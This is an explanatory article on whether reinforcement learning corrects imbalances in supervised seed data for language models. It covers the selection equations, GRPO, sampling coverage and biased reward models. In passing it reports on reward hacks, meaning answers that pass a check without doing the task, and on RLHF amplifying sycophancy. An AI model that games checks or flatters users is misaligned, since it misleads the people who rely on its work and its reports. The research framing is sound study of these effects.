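# Skew in supervised seed data and whether reinforcement learning corrects it

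## Seed data, reinforcement learning and what counts as correcting a skew

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) and writes by drawing one token after another. Developers first pre-train the model on a very large body of text, which gives it general knowledge. They then post-train it to answer questions, write code or operate tools, usually in two parts. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns from example answers, called seed data, warm-start data or cold-start data. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own answers, and the score of each one determines whether it becomes more or less likely.

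Seed data is never balanced. Some kinds of question, phrasing, format, refusal and opinion appear far more often than others. RL may later remove such an imbalance, leave it unchanged or make it worse, depending on how supervised training and RL work.

A seed set might contain 1,000 answers to maths questions, of which 900 work through the problem in prose and the other 100 use a short program to get the result.

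### What supervised training copies

For a prompt x and an example answer y, SFT adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives that answer. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as imitation of an expert. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the loss can be written as a sum with one term per token, as in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026). No term in that sum measures quality, so a clumsy example counts as much as a good one.

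Suppose nothing in a question hints at which pattern its answer will follow. For the 1,000 answers, the average loss from the choice of pattern is then −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of answering in prose. The loss is lowest at p = 0.9, where it is 0.33. It would be 0.47 for a model that wrote prose 99% of the time and 0.69 for one that split evenly between the patterns. Minimizing this loss therefore leads the model to write a program one time in ten, the same proportion as in the seed set.

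The same holds for any number of patterns. *LLM Biases* (2026) proves that this kind of loss is lowest when the model's probabilities in each context match the frequencies observed there. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) cautions that real training cannot be expected to reach this optimum, because data and models are limited and optimisation is imperfect.

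Supervised training can still come close to matching the frequencies in its seed data. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on 9 million puzzle games played by a scripted player. The player tries a familiar tool first and, after each failure, switches to another tool with a known probability. For one type of rule, that probability was 21% after one failure and 57% after two; the models switched 22% and 56% of the time. Matching is harder with ordinary seed data, which is much smaller and is used to train a model that already has its own tendencies. The SFT stage in *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), for example, used 1,410 examples and 25 updates, and a run that short can move a model only part of the way to the seed frequencies.

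Even so, developers do see over-represented patterns carry over from the training data into the model's output. *HaPRL* (2026), on training an agent to search images, describes removing examples full of stock phrases for recovering from a mistake. After SFT, the model repeated those phrases in endless loops in its own attempts.

### One step of reinforcement learning

RL doesn't use an example answer. Instead, the model, called the policy, samples a group of attempts at one prompt, and each attempt is scored. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each attempt's score. The difference, called the advantage, sets the direction and size of the update, so attempts that score above the mean become more likely and those below it become less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this method as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which takes less compute than training a second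 network to predict scores. The original version also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores, but some later versions omit this step.

Suppose the question needs several long multiplications, and the seeded model makes ten attempts, nine in prose and one with a program. The program and three of the prose attempts are right and score 1, and the other six score 0. The mean is 0.4, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.6 and each wrong one −0.4. The advantages of the nine prose attempts sum to 3 × 0.6 − 6 × 0.4 = −0.6, while the program has +0.6. The update therefore favours programs on this question, although three of the four right answers were in prose.

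If all ten attempts had been right, or all ten wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the group would have provided no training signal, whatever its mix of prose and programs. An easy question that both patterns solve every time therefore does nothing to change the 90/10 split.

Jiang and colleagues compare the SFT and RL updates, both of which move the model's parameters along the gradient of log π(y | x). SFT takes its answers from the data and weights them equally, while RL samples answers from the model and weights each by its score. Lambert adds in *Q&A 3*, a set of course slides on post-training, that RL lowers the probability of attempts that score below the average, which SFT cannot do. However, RL acts directly only on what the model samples, so its effect depends heavily on coverage, the probability that the starting policy gives to answers that would earn a reward.

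In the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) sorts post-training into two kinds by how answers are judged. A verifiable reward comes from a program, such as a unit test or a comparison with the known answer. Preference optimisation relies on a learned judgment of taste. People or models mark which of two answers is better, and a reward model learns from these pairs to score new answers. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves.

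Many recipes also penalize the policy's KL divergence from a frozen reference model, usually the SFT model. Others omit this penalty, particularly when the reward is verifiable.

This literature often uses two measurements, policy entropy and pass@k. Policy entropy measures how spread out the model's choices are. A 50/50 split between prose and programs has an entropy of 1 bit, the 90/10 split has 0.47, and a model that always writes prose has zero. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If only a program can solve a question, and always does, the 90/10 model has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@10 of 65%. Developers use pass@k to find questions a model can learn from during RL. For example, *KnowGPO* (2026) kept 649 search questions on which the seeded model's pass@5 was between 0.4 and 0.6.

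### Why developers seed first

RL can start without any seed data. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model called R1-Zero that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained this way. DeepSeek rewarded the model only for correct answers and for following a required layout. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one solution.

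DeepSeek therefore added a supervised cold start before RL when it trained R1, the released model. It sampled solutions from R1-Zero, kept those that were correct and readable, and had human annotators and another model rewrite them as a conversational, first-person train of thought, which produced a few thousand examples. The model trained on these examples followed instructions much better than R1-Zero (71.7% against 46.6% on the IFEval test) but did worse on AIME, at 59.0%. The next round of RL raised the AIME score to 74.0%, and the finished R1, after another round each of SFT and RL, scored 79.8%.

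One deliberate choice in those examples was still visible in the final model, R1, which tends to write "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or used no pronoun. This is weak evidence that RL did not change the phrasing, because DeepSeek gives no counts and the second round of SFT may have strengthened the pattern again. But one would expect RL to leave the pronoun unchanged, since it doesn't affect whether an answer is right.

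The order is still common. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from SK Telecom, describes two SFT stages totalling about 9 million examples, followed by several stages of RL. The amount of seed data varies widely. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) reports using more than 290 billion tokens of it to prepare the policy for RL. When the seed set is small, the aim is often just to make a useful behaviour appear now and then. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a cold start after which the model combined reasoning with tool calls only occasionally, and treats that as a sufficient basis for RL.

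Seeding does not always raise the final score. In *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), runs with and without a cold start ended at similar accuracy, although the unseeded runs sometimes collapsed into garbled tool calls and the seeded ones never did. Not all training follows the usual sequence of SFT and then RL. *K2-Horizon* (2026) applied SFT after RL on three of its models, and *Thomson* (2026) warm-started RL with DPO after finding that SFT quickly eroded general ability.

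### What a skew is

A skew is the gap between a behaviour's share of the seed data and the share the developer wants from the finished model. The 90/10 seed set has no skew if programs are the right choice for one maths question in ten. If they are right for four in ten, the skew is 30 percentage points. So an uneven count is not enough to establish a skew. In the seed set of *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), at most 20% of examples contain an action that deletes stored evidence, and whether that is too few depends on how often real tasks require deletion.

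The imbalance may lie in the prompts or in the answers. The prompts for A.X K2 are imbalanced, with general requests making up about 42% of the examples and safety prompts less than 1%. Given the result on frequencies in each context, this need not distort the answer to any given prompt; it mostly means the model gets less practice on the rare ones. When the answers are skewed, the same sort of question gets, for example, prose nine times out of ten, and the model learns to respond in that ratio. The distinction is less clear on unfamiliar prompts, where a model may well fall back on whatever it saw most.

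A behaviour can occur at the right overall rate but in the wrong places. If the 90/10 model writes programs for one question in ten, as wanted, but uses them for simple sums and does long multiplications in prose, it has a conditional skew but no overall skew. The A.X K2 developers encountered a conditional skew in their model, which can reason at length before answering or answer at once, as the user chooses. They observed that the long reasoning examples could dominate training until the model reasoned at length even when told not to. To correct this, they built a seed set that pairs each prompt with one answer of each kind, so that only the instruction distinguishes the two cases. The overall imbalance remained, with reasoning text outweighing the rest by about 13 to 1 in tokens.

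Overall frequency can also mislead in the other direction, because a model can keep using tools often without benefiting from them. *PRIOR* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) seeded one model in three ways, with 75% of the examples using tools each time but with different numbers of calls per example. After identical RL, accuracy was between 66% and 68% in all three cases, while the share of attempts that used a tool was 75%, 21% and 5%. The model that used tools most often was just as accurate with them switched off, so the calls gave it no net benefit.

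How far RL can correct a skew depends on whether the behaviour affects the score. On long multiplications, the choice between reasoning in prose and writing a program affects the score because one method is right more often, whereas opening an answer with "Sure" normally has no effect. Developers can change which behaviours affect the score. The reward for correct answers did not penalise R1-Zero for mixing languages, so when DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language and accepted a slight loss of performance.

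### Four outcomes

Suppose now that the developer wants the model to write programs in 40% of its answers to calculation questions of every kind, that the seeded model writes them in 10%, and that RL uses only maths questions. Physics questions represent everything outside the RL training set. The figures are invented to make the outcomes easy to distinguish.

| Outcome of RL | Programs on maths questions | Programs on physics questions |
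|---|---|---|
| Preserved | 10% | 10% |
| Amplified | 2% | 2% |
| Corrected | 40% | 40% |
| Corrected only on prompts like those trained on | 40% | 10% |

In practice, a partial move, such as from 10% to 25%, also counts as correction. A developer who tests only on maths cannot tell apart the cases in the last two rows.

RL both corrected and amplified skews in the puzzle models of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues. Where the familiar tool rarely stops working for good, one failure is too little reason to switch, and RL cut switching at that point from 22% to 10%. Switching is the better choice after two failures, and RL raised it from 56% to 77%. But when the researchers limited switches to at most 1 in 232 decisions in the training games, none of 90 runs learned to switch. RL kept rewarding the familiar tool and cut the already small probability of switching by between a quarter and a half.

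How far a change spreads beyond the training prompts is less settled. In the same puzzle world, runs that learned to switch mostly did so for all nine rules tested. In one run, the probability of switching rose by 93 percentage points on a rule where the model had never tried the alternative during RL. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports more local effects. After a model received random rewards on 100 maths prompts, its score on GSM8K, a test of school maths, fell from 86% to about 32%, while general knowledge and instruction following fell by only two or three points. That experiment didn't correct anything, so it is evidence about how far RL's effects spread more than about skew. The nine puzzle rules also share one structure, which makes transfer between them easier than transfer from maths to physics would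 be.

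## How reward moves probability between competing behaviours

In the long-multiplication example, one RL update moved probability from prose to programs. Over many updates on the same question, the shift depends on how common each habit is and how often it succeeds. Hu and colleagues derive an equation for this shift in the case of a single prompt, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

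### The selection equation

Let p(τ) be the probability of one complete attempt τ, R(τ) its reward, and A the model's current accuracy on the prompt, which is also the average reward. The derivation starts from the rule

dp(τ)/dt = (R(τ) − A) p(τ),

where t measures the amount of training. An attempt gains or loses probability in proportion to its advantage and to the probability it already has. Biologists know this as the replicator equation, in which types spread or die out according to how their fitness compares with the population average.

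Now let I be the share of attempts that use some habit, such as working in prose. Let C be the success rate of those attempts and D the success rate of all the others, so that A = IC + (1 − I)D. Right answers that use the habit have a total probability of IC. Summing the rule over every attempt with the habit therefore gives dI/dt = IC − IA = I(C − A). Since C − A equals (1 − I)(C − D), the result is

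dI/dt = I(1 − I)(C − D).

The habit spreads while it succeeds more often than the alternatives and shrinks while it succeeds less often. Its current share affects the speed of the change but not the direction. Suppose prose has a 90% share and is right half the time, while programs are right 70% of the time. The share of prose then starts to fall at 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.018 per unit of t. At a 50% share it would fall at 0.05.

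The equation is simpler in terms of a habit's odds, I/(1 − I), which are 9 for a habit with a 90% share. Dividing dI/dt by I(1 − I) gives the rate of change of the log-odds, which is exactly C − D. A 90% habit and a 50% habit with the same success rates lose log-odds equally fast, but the 90% habit takes longer to stop being the usual choice because it starts with higher odds.

### Where the movement stops

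In this model, the habit with the lower success rate doesn't die out, because the success rates C and D change too. RL also favours right attempts over wrong ones within each habit, and similar algebra gives dC/dt = C(1 − C) and dD/dt = D(1 − D). Both rates climb towards 1, so the gap between them closes and the habit's share stops changing.

The end point follows from the first rule. Its solution makes p(τ) at time t proportional to its starting value times e^(R(τ)t). Every right attempt grows by the same factor relative to the wrong ones, so two right attempts keep the ratio they started with while the wrong ones vanish. The policy ends as the starting policy conditioned on success, which is the distribution one would get by sampling from the starting model and throwing away every wrong answer. Writing C₀ and D₀ for the success rates at the start,

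final odds = starting odds × C₀/D₀.

If a model answers in prose 90% of the time and writes a program the other 10%, and prose is right 50% of the time and programs 70%, then 100 attempts contain 45 right answers in prose and 7 right programs. Prose therefore ends with 45/52 of the probability, or 87%. If prose is right only 5% of the time, it produces 4.5 right answers to the programs' 7 and ends with 39%. The table gives other cases, all starting from 90% prose.

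| Success rate of prose at the start | Success rate of programs at the start | Final share of prose |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 93% |
| 60% | 60% | 90% |
| 50% | 70% | 87% |
| 5% | 70% | 39% |
| 0% | 70% | 0% |

On this account, reward corrects the skew only weakly unless the more common behaviour nearly always fails. For programs to rise from 10% of answers to 40%, they would have to be correct six times as often as prose answers.

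*Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) reaches the same end point for RL with a KL penalty. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes this kind of RL as a filter that removes answers that fail the check but does not change the odds between equally rewarded answers. The odds stay the same because the objective depends only on the total probability of right answers, not on how the model divides it among them, as *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out.

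A filter can still change a share pooled across many prompts, because prompts on which accuracy rises contribute more right answers to the pool. In the environment of *Wrong the Same Way*, this effect alone moved the pooled share of reward hacks (answers that pass the check without doing the task properly) by 5.7 percentage points, with no change in the share on any single prompt. A before-and-after comparison of pooled shares can therefore show a shift even when RL has not changed the mix of right answers on any prompt.

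### Why real runs can go further

The formula relies on assumptions that don't hold in real training. It assumes that each prompt has its own table of probabilities, which training can adjust one attempt at a time until the wrong answers are gone, and that every possible attempt starts with a nonzero probability. It also assumes that each update maximizes expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy, which Hu and colleagues note is not an exact reformulation of GRPO.

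A real run may not revisit a prompt often enough for the model to perfect its responses to it. Hu and colleagues used 32 updates of 512 questions each, or one pass through their 16,384 training questions. With five attempts per question and no second visit, most of what the model learned about when to use tools must have come from other questions, through the parameters that all prompts share. In one run, the share of attempts that used tools fell from 51% before RL to 5% at the end. On a single prompt, the formula would give a fall that large only if attempts without tools were 18 times as accurate as attempts with them.

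If training can instead change which habit the model picks but not how well each one works, C and D stay fixed. The log-odds then move at a rate of C − D throughout training, and the better habit eventually takes over completely. With success rates of 50% and 70%, prose would fall from 90% to 50% after 11 units of t and to 10% after 22, whereas under the filter formula it would settle at 87%.

Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, adopt this assumption and give some evidence for it. They sorted models' solutions to four kinds of maths task into patterns, such as checking each step or checking only at the end. To measure a pattern's success rate, they gave the model the beginning of a solution in that pattern and let it finish. RL moved probability towards the patterns that succeeded most often, while the success rates of individual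 patterns sometimes hardly changed. These rates were most clearly stable in a puzzle about reaching a target number by addition and subtraction. The sorting is a weak point because, for most tasks, another language model identified the patterns.

In Chen and colleagues' theory, an unfavourable seed mix delays the best pattern's takeover but doesn't prevent it. If the second-best pattern succeeds more often than the model does on average, it can also gain probability at first and hold back the best one. Their bound on the length of this stage can grow faster than exponentially as the best pattern's starting share shrinks relative to its competitors. A run with a fixed budget could easily end before this stage does.

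Real runs probably fall between the two models. Both habits soon succeed every time on easy questions, so reward stops favouring either one there. On hard questions some attempts still fail, and reward continues to favour the better habit. Because prompts share parameters, training on hard questions can also change the model's habit on easy ones, where reward does not oppose the change.

However, sharing parameters doesn't always help the right behaviour. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that learning to solve some problems lowered a model's confidence in correct solutions to others, and that models tended to concentrate on one strategy across different problems. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues that, among correct methods, RL favours widely useful ones, such as brute-force calculation, over difficult, specialised ones. A rare behaviour may therefore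 become less likely even on the questions it suits best.

A plain gradient step changes the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, and it changes the logit of a rarely sampled behaviour less. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that the resulting equation is similar to the replicator equation but not identical. For two behaviours with fixed success rates C and D, where I is the first behaviour's share, the log-odds change at a rate of 2I(1 − I)(C − D) instead of C − D. A strong skew therefore slows its own correction. A 90/10 mix moves at about a third of the speed of an even mix, and a 99/1 mix moves at 4% of that speed.

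Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a more drastic result for GRPO without a KL penalty. They group the answers to a prompt into a few kinds, each wholly right or wholly wrong, and find that whichever right kind is most common at the start eventually takes all the probability. Right answers in prose can be treated as one kind and right programs as another. If a model starts with 90% prose and 10% programs, and these succeed 50% and 70% of the time, prose supplies 45 of every 52 right answers, so it would end at 100% despite being less accurate. If prose succeeded only 5% of the time, programs would supply most of the right answers and would end at 100% instead.

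These equations describe average behaviour. Real groups contain only a few attempts, and Rad and colleagues compare the resulting randomness to genetic drift. The typical size of these random changes shrinks with the square root of the group size, so in small groups chance can shift probability between two behaviours that succeed equally often.

### Matching methods to problem types

In the cases so far, one habit has been better than the other on the given prompt. When the best method varies from prompt to prompt, a model need not settle on one method, even though all prompts share its parameters, provided it can tell the types of problem apart. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, tested this with arithmetic modulo 11. They replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols so that their 1.5-billion-parameter model could rely less on arithmetic it already knew.

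The problems come in two types. An evaluation problem gives a number and a list of operations and asks for the result, while an inversion problem gives the operations and the result and asks for the original number. Forward reasoning applies the operations in order, which suits evaluation. Backward reasoning starts from the result and undoes the operations, which suits inversion. Either method can solve either type, but the unsuitable one involves awkward algebra and fails much more often.

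The seed set contained 2,048 examples with two to five operations, split evenly between the two problem types. In the mixed version, each example's method was chosen at random, so the seeded model chose between the methods more or less at random. This skew is conditional rather than overall, because each method makes up half the examples but often appears on the wrong type of problem. The researchers then ran GRPO on problems with six to nine operations and rewarded only the final answer. After about 40 steps the model had learned to match the method to the problem. Its accuracy on these longer problems eventually rose from 47% to 96%.

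When a model was seeded with a single method, reward had no second method to shift probability toward. The forward-only model's accuracy rose only from 57% to 58%. The backward-only model improved from 25% to 51%, but the whole gain came from inversion problems, which its one method already suited.

The mixed model's final score also reflects improvement within each method, which corresponds to rising C and D. This improvement was slower than learning which method to choose, and it needed harder problems. When RL used only problems as short as those in the seed set, accuracy on longer problems rose from 47% to 60%, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues attribute that gain to better selection alone.

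The next experiment varied the mix of RL problems while keeping the seed mix even. With evaluation and inversion problems in proportions of 50-50, 75-25 and 90-10, forward reasoning made up about 50%, 75% and 90% of answers, and accuracy was nearly perfect in all three cases. The model was using the suitable method for each problem, so the share of forward reasoning closely matched the share of evaluation problems. In the 90-10 case, forward reasoning grew from about half of all answers to nine in ten, which could look like RL amplifying a bias to someone who saw only the overall count.

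Selection here also went further than the filter formula predicts. Judging by the single-method models, the starting success rates on long inversion problems were roughly 39% for backward reasoning and 11% for forward reasoning. From an even split, the formula gives backward reasoning a final share of 78%. But the trained mixed model solved 94% of these problems. The forward-only model was still at 11% on inversion after RL, and if forward reasoning had the same success rate in the mixed model, that model can have used it on at most about 7% of the problems. Forward reasoning kept failing, so the pressure against it would have continued until the model had almost stopped using it.

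This is good evidence that RL can correct a conditional skew when the prompt shows which method is needed and the wrong method usually fails. It is weaker evidence about a seed set that favours one method 90 to 10, which the experiment did not include. The results also come from one small model on artificial problems, with three runs per setting.

### When the reward model shares the bias

Strictly, C and D are the rates at which attempts earn a reward, which can differ from the rates at which they are right if the check is faulty. Rad and colleagues show that random errors mainly slow training, rather than change its outcome, as long as right answers pass more often than wrong ones. If wrong answers pass more often, accuracy falls. Their runs on Python coding tasks, with artificial errors added to the check, had the same turning point. But a check that consistently favours one habit raises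 that habit's rate of reward and so changes which habit spreads.

Learned reward models are especially open to this because they imitate people's preferences. They give scores on a scale, but the selection equation still applies if average scores replace success rates. A behaviour spreads when answers that show it score higher on average than answers that don't. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), on models that tell users what they want to hear, proves that an ideally fitted reward model gives the behaviour this advantage exactly when a suitable average of the labellers' comparisons favours it. The average determines only the initial direction of change. Under strong optimisation, the few highest-scoring answers matter most and can reverse that direction.

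In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured one such preference, which they call typicality bias. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters score correctness and helpfulness separately. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness scores. Raters tended to give the higher helpfulness score to the answer to which a pre-trained model assigned the higher probability per token. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference in typicality multiplied an answer's odds of being rated more helpful by 1.42 when Llama 3.1 405B supplied the probabilities and by 1.47 when GLM 4.5 did.

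Raters also tended to prefer the more typical answer in four other preference datasets, one of which used GPT-4 as the rater. The preferred answer was the more typical one in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the model used to measure typicality. Most of these datasets lack separate correctness scores, so part of the effect could come from typical answers being better.

To work out the effect on RL, Zhang and colleagues write the learned reward as an answer's true quality plus α log π_ref, leaving aside a noise term. π_ref is the answer's probability under the reference model, and α is the strength of the bias. With a KL coefficient of β, the best policy raises the reference probabilities to the power 1 + α/β among answers of equal quality. If α equals β, the power is 2, so a habit with a 90% share goes from odds of 9 to 1 to odds of 81 to 1, or a 99% share, even though it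 is no better than the alternative. For the rarer habit to keep its 10%, the true quality of its answers would have to be higher by α log 9, or about 2.2α.

The HelpSteer estimate of α, 0.57 with Llama, can't go directly into this formula because it comes from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Zhang and colleagues also measured typicality with pre-trained models that had seen no seed data. Their result therefore supports amplification of a seed skew only where raters prefer what the seed data over-represents. If the seed data over-represents an unusual style, a preference for typical text works against the skew.

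Reward models may favour the same answers as the seed data partly because the same families of model often supply answers for both seed and preference datasets. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a weak but statistically significant correlation, in every reward model it tested, between an answer's score and how typical the answer was of particular language models. The paper suggests that the correlation arises because preference datasets contain many answers by models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. A developer who also takes seed answers from one of those families could therefore reward the seed data's own phrasing, although some of the correlations may be negative and penalise a model's style.

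A reward model can learn a strong bias from very little data. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), a reward model trained on 71,600 preference pairs favoured answers with lists 51% of the time. Adding 0.7% of data that favoured lists raised this to 77.5%.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve raters' preference for conventional answers, so collecting more comparisons from the same raters doesn't solve the problem. Changing the comparisons helps somewhat. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes adding pairs in which the answer with an over-rewarded feature is marked as the worse one. Further training the reward models on these pairs reduced the average mismatch between their preferences and people's by 6.9%.

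## Whether the rare behaviour is ever sampled

Reinforcement learning changes a behaviour's probability in proportion to its current value, so a behaviour that starts at zero stays there. A language model gives nearly every possible text some probability, but a training run makes a limited number of attempts. Whether reinforcement learning corrects the skew therefore depends on whether the rare behaviour is sampled and rewarded often enough during the run. If a single attempt shows the behaviour and earns a reward with probability q, a group of N attempts contains at least one such success with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N.

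A model that writes programs 10% of the time samples them often enough for RL to reinforce them. If 70% of its programs are correct, the probability q that a sample is a correct program is 7%, and 44% of groups of eight samples contain at least one. If the model wrote a program only once in 10,000 attempts, at the same accuracy, a correct one would appear in about one group in 1,800. In all the other groups, only prose could be rewarded, which would raise the probability of prose and reduce that of everything else. A behaviour that is too rare can therefore become even rarer during RL, even when it is the better choice.

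### A puzzle with a known right answer

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues built their puzzle world to measure how rare is too rare. In a typical game, a locked chest blocks the exit from a room, and a key and a hammer lie beside it. Normally the key works on 80% of tries and the hammer never works. In a small share of games, ν, the lock has changed, so that only the hammer works. A failed try always produces the same message, "nothing", whether the cause is bad luck or a changed lock. After k failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

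π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2^k).

If only one more try is possible, the hammer succeeds with probability π and the key with probability 0.8(1 − π), so the hammer is the better choice once π exceeds 0.44. When ν is 5%, π passes that threshold after the second failure.

The scripted player in the training games switches to the hammer with probability π(k). Adding games by a second player makes switching rarer, because that player keeps using the key until the key has failed four times, which is too late to win under the step limit used in RL. Changing the mix varies the frequency of switching after two failures from 1 in 23 decisions to 1 in 23,000.

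Each model then made 102,400 attempts during RL, with a reward for leaving the room in time. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine rules tested, 53 for all nine, and 19 for some of them. The same starting model could succeed with one group size and fail with another. Where the switch was most common, 9 of 10 runs learned it with groups of 4 or 16 attempts, but only 3 of 10 did with groups of 64, although every run made the same total number of attempts.

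### Counting successful groups

The group size matters because a group needs only one winning switch to push the model towards the hammer, and a second winner adds little. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues therefore count successful groups, meaning those in which at least one attempt switches and wins. The expected number, D, is the sum of 1 − (1 − q)^N over all the groups in a run, with q measured on the starting model for each group's problem. It can be calculated before RL begins. Across 400 runs, the chance of learning the switch on most of the rules followed the curve

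P = 1 − exp(−exp(−5.75 + 3.47 log₁₀ D)).

About 10 expected groups give a one-in-ten chance, 35 give even odds and 80 give nine in ten.

For example, a run of 102,400 attempts in groups of 8 has 12,800 groups. If a behaviour succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on every problem, each group has a 0.8% chance of containing a success, so about 102 groups in the run will contain one. The table applies the puzzle world's curve to this and other success rates.

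| Success rate of the rare behaviour | Expected successful groups | Chance that the run learns it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 attempts | 102 | 97% |
| 1 in 2,900 attempts | 35 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 attempts | 10 | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 attempts | 1 | 0.3% |

Sampling the rare behaviour goes from nearly certain to nearly impossible as the success rate falls by a factor of 100. Near the middle of that range, one run can sample the behaviour while another with the same setup never does, so one failed run is weak evidence that RL cannot correct a skew.

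The table assumes the same success rate on every problem. In the puzzle, switching can win only if the lock has changed. If the lock has changed in one problem out of 20, an average success rate of 1 in 1,000 means 1 in 50 on those problems and zero on the rest. Groups of 8 then give about 95 successful groups. Groups of 256 give at most about 20, because the run has only 400 groups and about 20 of them involve a changed lock. On the same curve, the chance of learning falls from 95% with groups of 8 to 25% with groups of 256. Many small groups therefore make it more likely that the model learns a behaviour that is right only in unusual situations.

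A larger budget also helps. On the standard budget, no run learned the switch that appeared in 1 of 232 decisions. With four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned it, close to the predicted 15.1. Based on the count, a run would need about 40 times the standard budget to have an even chance of learning a switch ten times rarer.

How training is divided up also matters. With the number of groups held constant, 6 of 10 runs learned the switch when each problem appeared once, and all 10 did when each appeared 32 or 64 times, because practice on a problem raised the chance of success at the next visit. Restarting from the original model lost that progress. A single long run succeeded for 9 of 10 starting models, while eight short runs with the same total amount of training produced at least one success for only 3 of 10.

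The thresholds of 10, 35 and 80 are specific to this puzzle and training recipe. The models had at most 85 million parameters, and the experiments studied only one skill, switching tools after a failure. The researchers also tried twelve variations of the recipe. Lowering the learning rate raised the number of groups needed two- to threefold, and the fitted curve could not predict results for recipes outside the range already tried. But in every setting, the number of successful groups predicted the outcome better than the number of winning attempts or distinct problems solved, so it is a reasonable quantity to estimate elsewhere, though the number required will differ.

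### Partial credit

The puzzle's reward is sparse, so an attempt earns nothing unless it succeeds completely. A dense reward gives partial credit, so the model can learn from attempts that fail. Clay and colleagues compared the two by training models to produce an exact film quotation. The sparse reward required the whole quotation, while the dense one rose as the answer needed fewer single-character edits to match it. They also trained a model on one AIME problem, with a second model giving partial credit for five steps of the solution.

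| Model and task | Success before RL | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, quotation | 3.5% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, quotation | 0.5% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, quotation | 0.3% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, quotation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME problem | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |

The rows compare models of different sizes and generations, so not every difference comes from coverage. Comparing the same model with and without seeding is cleaner. When a fifth of Qwen3-1.7B's SFT examples contained the quotation, the model produced it 14% of the time before RL and 98.7% after RL with the sparse reward. Without those examples, the same RL raised the rate from 0.5% to 10%.

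The AIME result suggests that a low starting rate does not fully explain a stalled run. At a success rate of 3.9%, about 27% of groups of eight would contain a right answer, a far larger share than the puzzle runs needed. Clay and colleagues attribute the stall to the rarity of complete solutions, but a similar starting rate was enough for the quotation.

Dense reward eased the limit but did not remove it, since Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation under either reward. Partial credit can also reinforce a wrong answer. After training that suppressed 117, the correct answer to the AIME problem, the model's average dense reward rose to about 0.6 while its success rate stayed at zero. The near miss 118 received exactly 0.6, so the model may have settled on that answer. The judge's five steps were also written for a single problem whose solution the researchers already knew. Designing partial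 credit for a rare behaviour across thousands of varied prompts would be much harder.

### Too much supervised training

Seeding raises coverage of the behaviours it demonstrates, but long training on a narrow set can lower coverage of everything else. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tested this on hard maths problems, chosen because the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed all 128 attempts at each. RL alone raised success on these problems to 13.6% per attempt, while a warm start on complete human-written solutions left success at 2.0%. A milder warm start, which combined the opening of a human solution with a successful continuation by the model, reached 5.1%.

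The researchers attribute the failure to a collapse in policy entropy, which fell after the warm start and stayed low throughout RL. Attempts at the same problem then began in nearly the same way, so a group of attempts explored little more than a single one would. Stopping SFT early avoided the collapse but left a model that could not reliably write in either its own style or the style of the human solutions. Part of the damage therefore comes from the mismatch between the human solutions and the model's usual reasoning, and a seed set closer to that reasoning might do less harm.

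Qu and colleagues got better results by putting the opening of a human solution in the prompt as a hint than by training the model to imitate it. Half the RL prompts included the hint, and the model was rewarded for its own continuations on those and for its unaided attempts on the rest. On the hard problems without any hint, pass@16 rose to 42.5%, compared with 32.9% for ordinary RL. The hint made the first successes possible, and what the model learned from them carried over to prompts without it.

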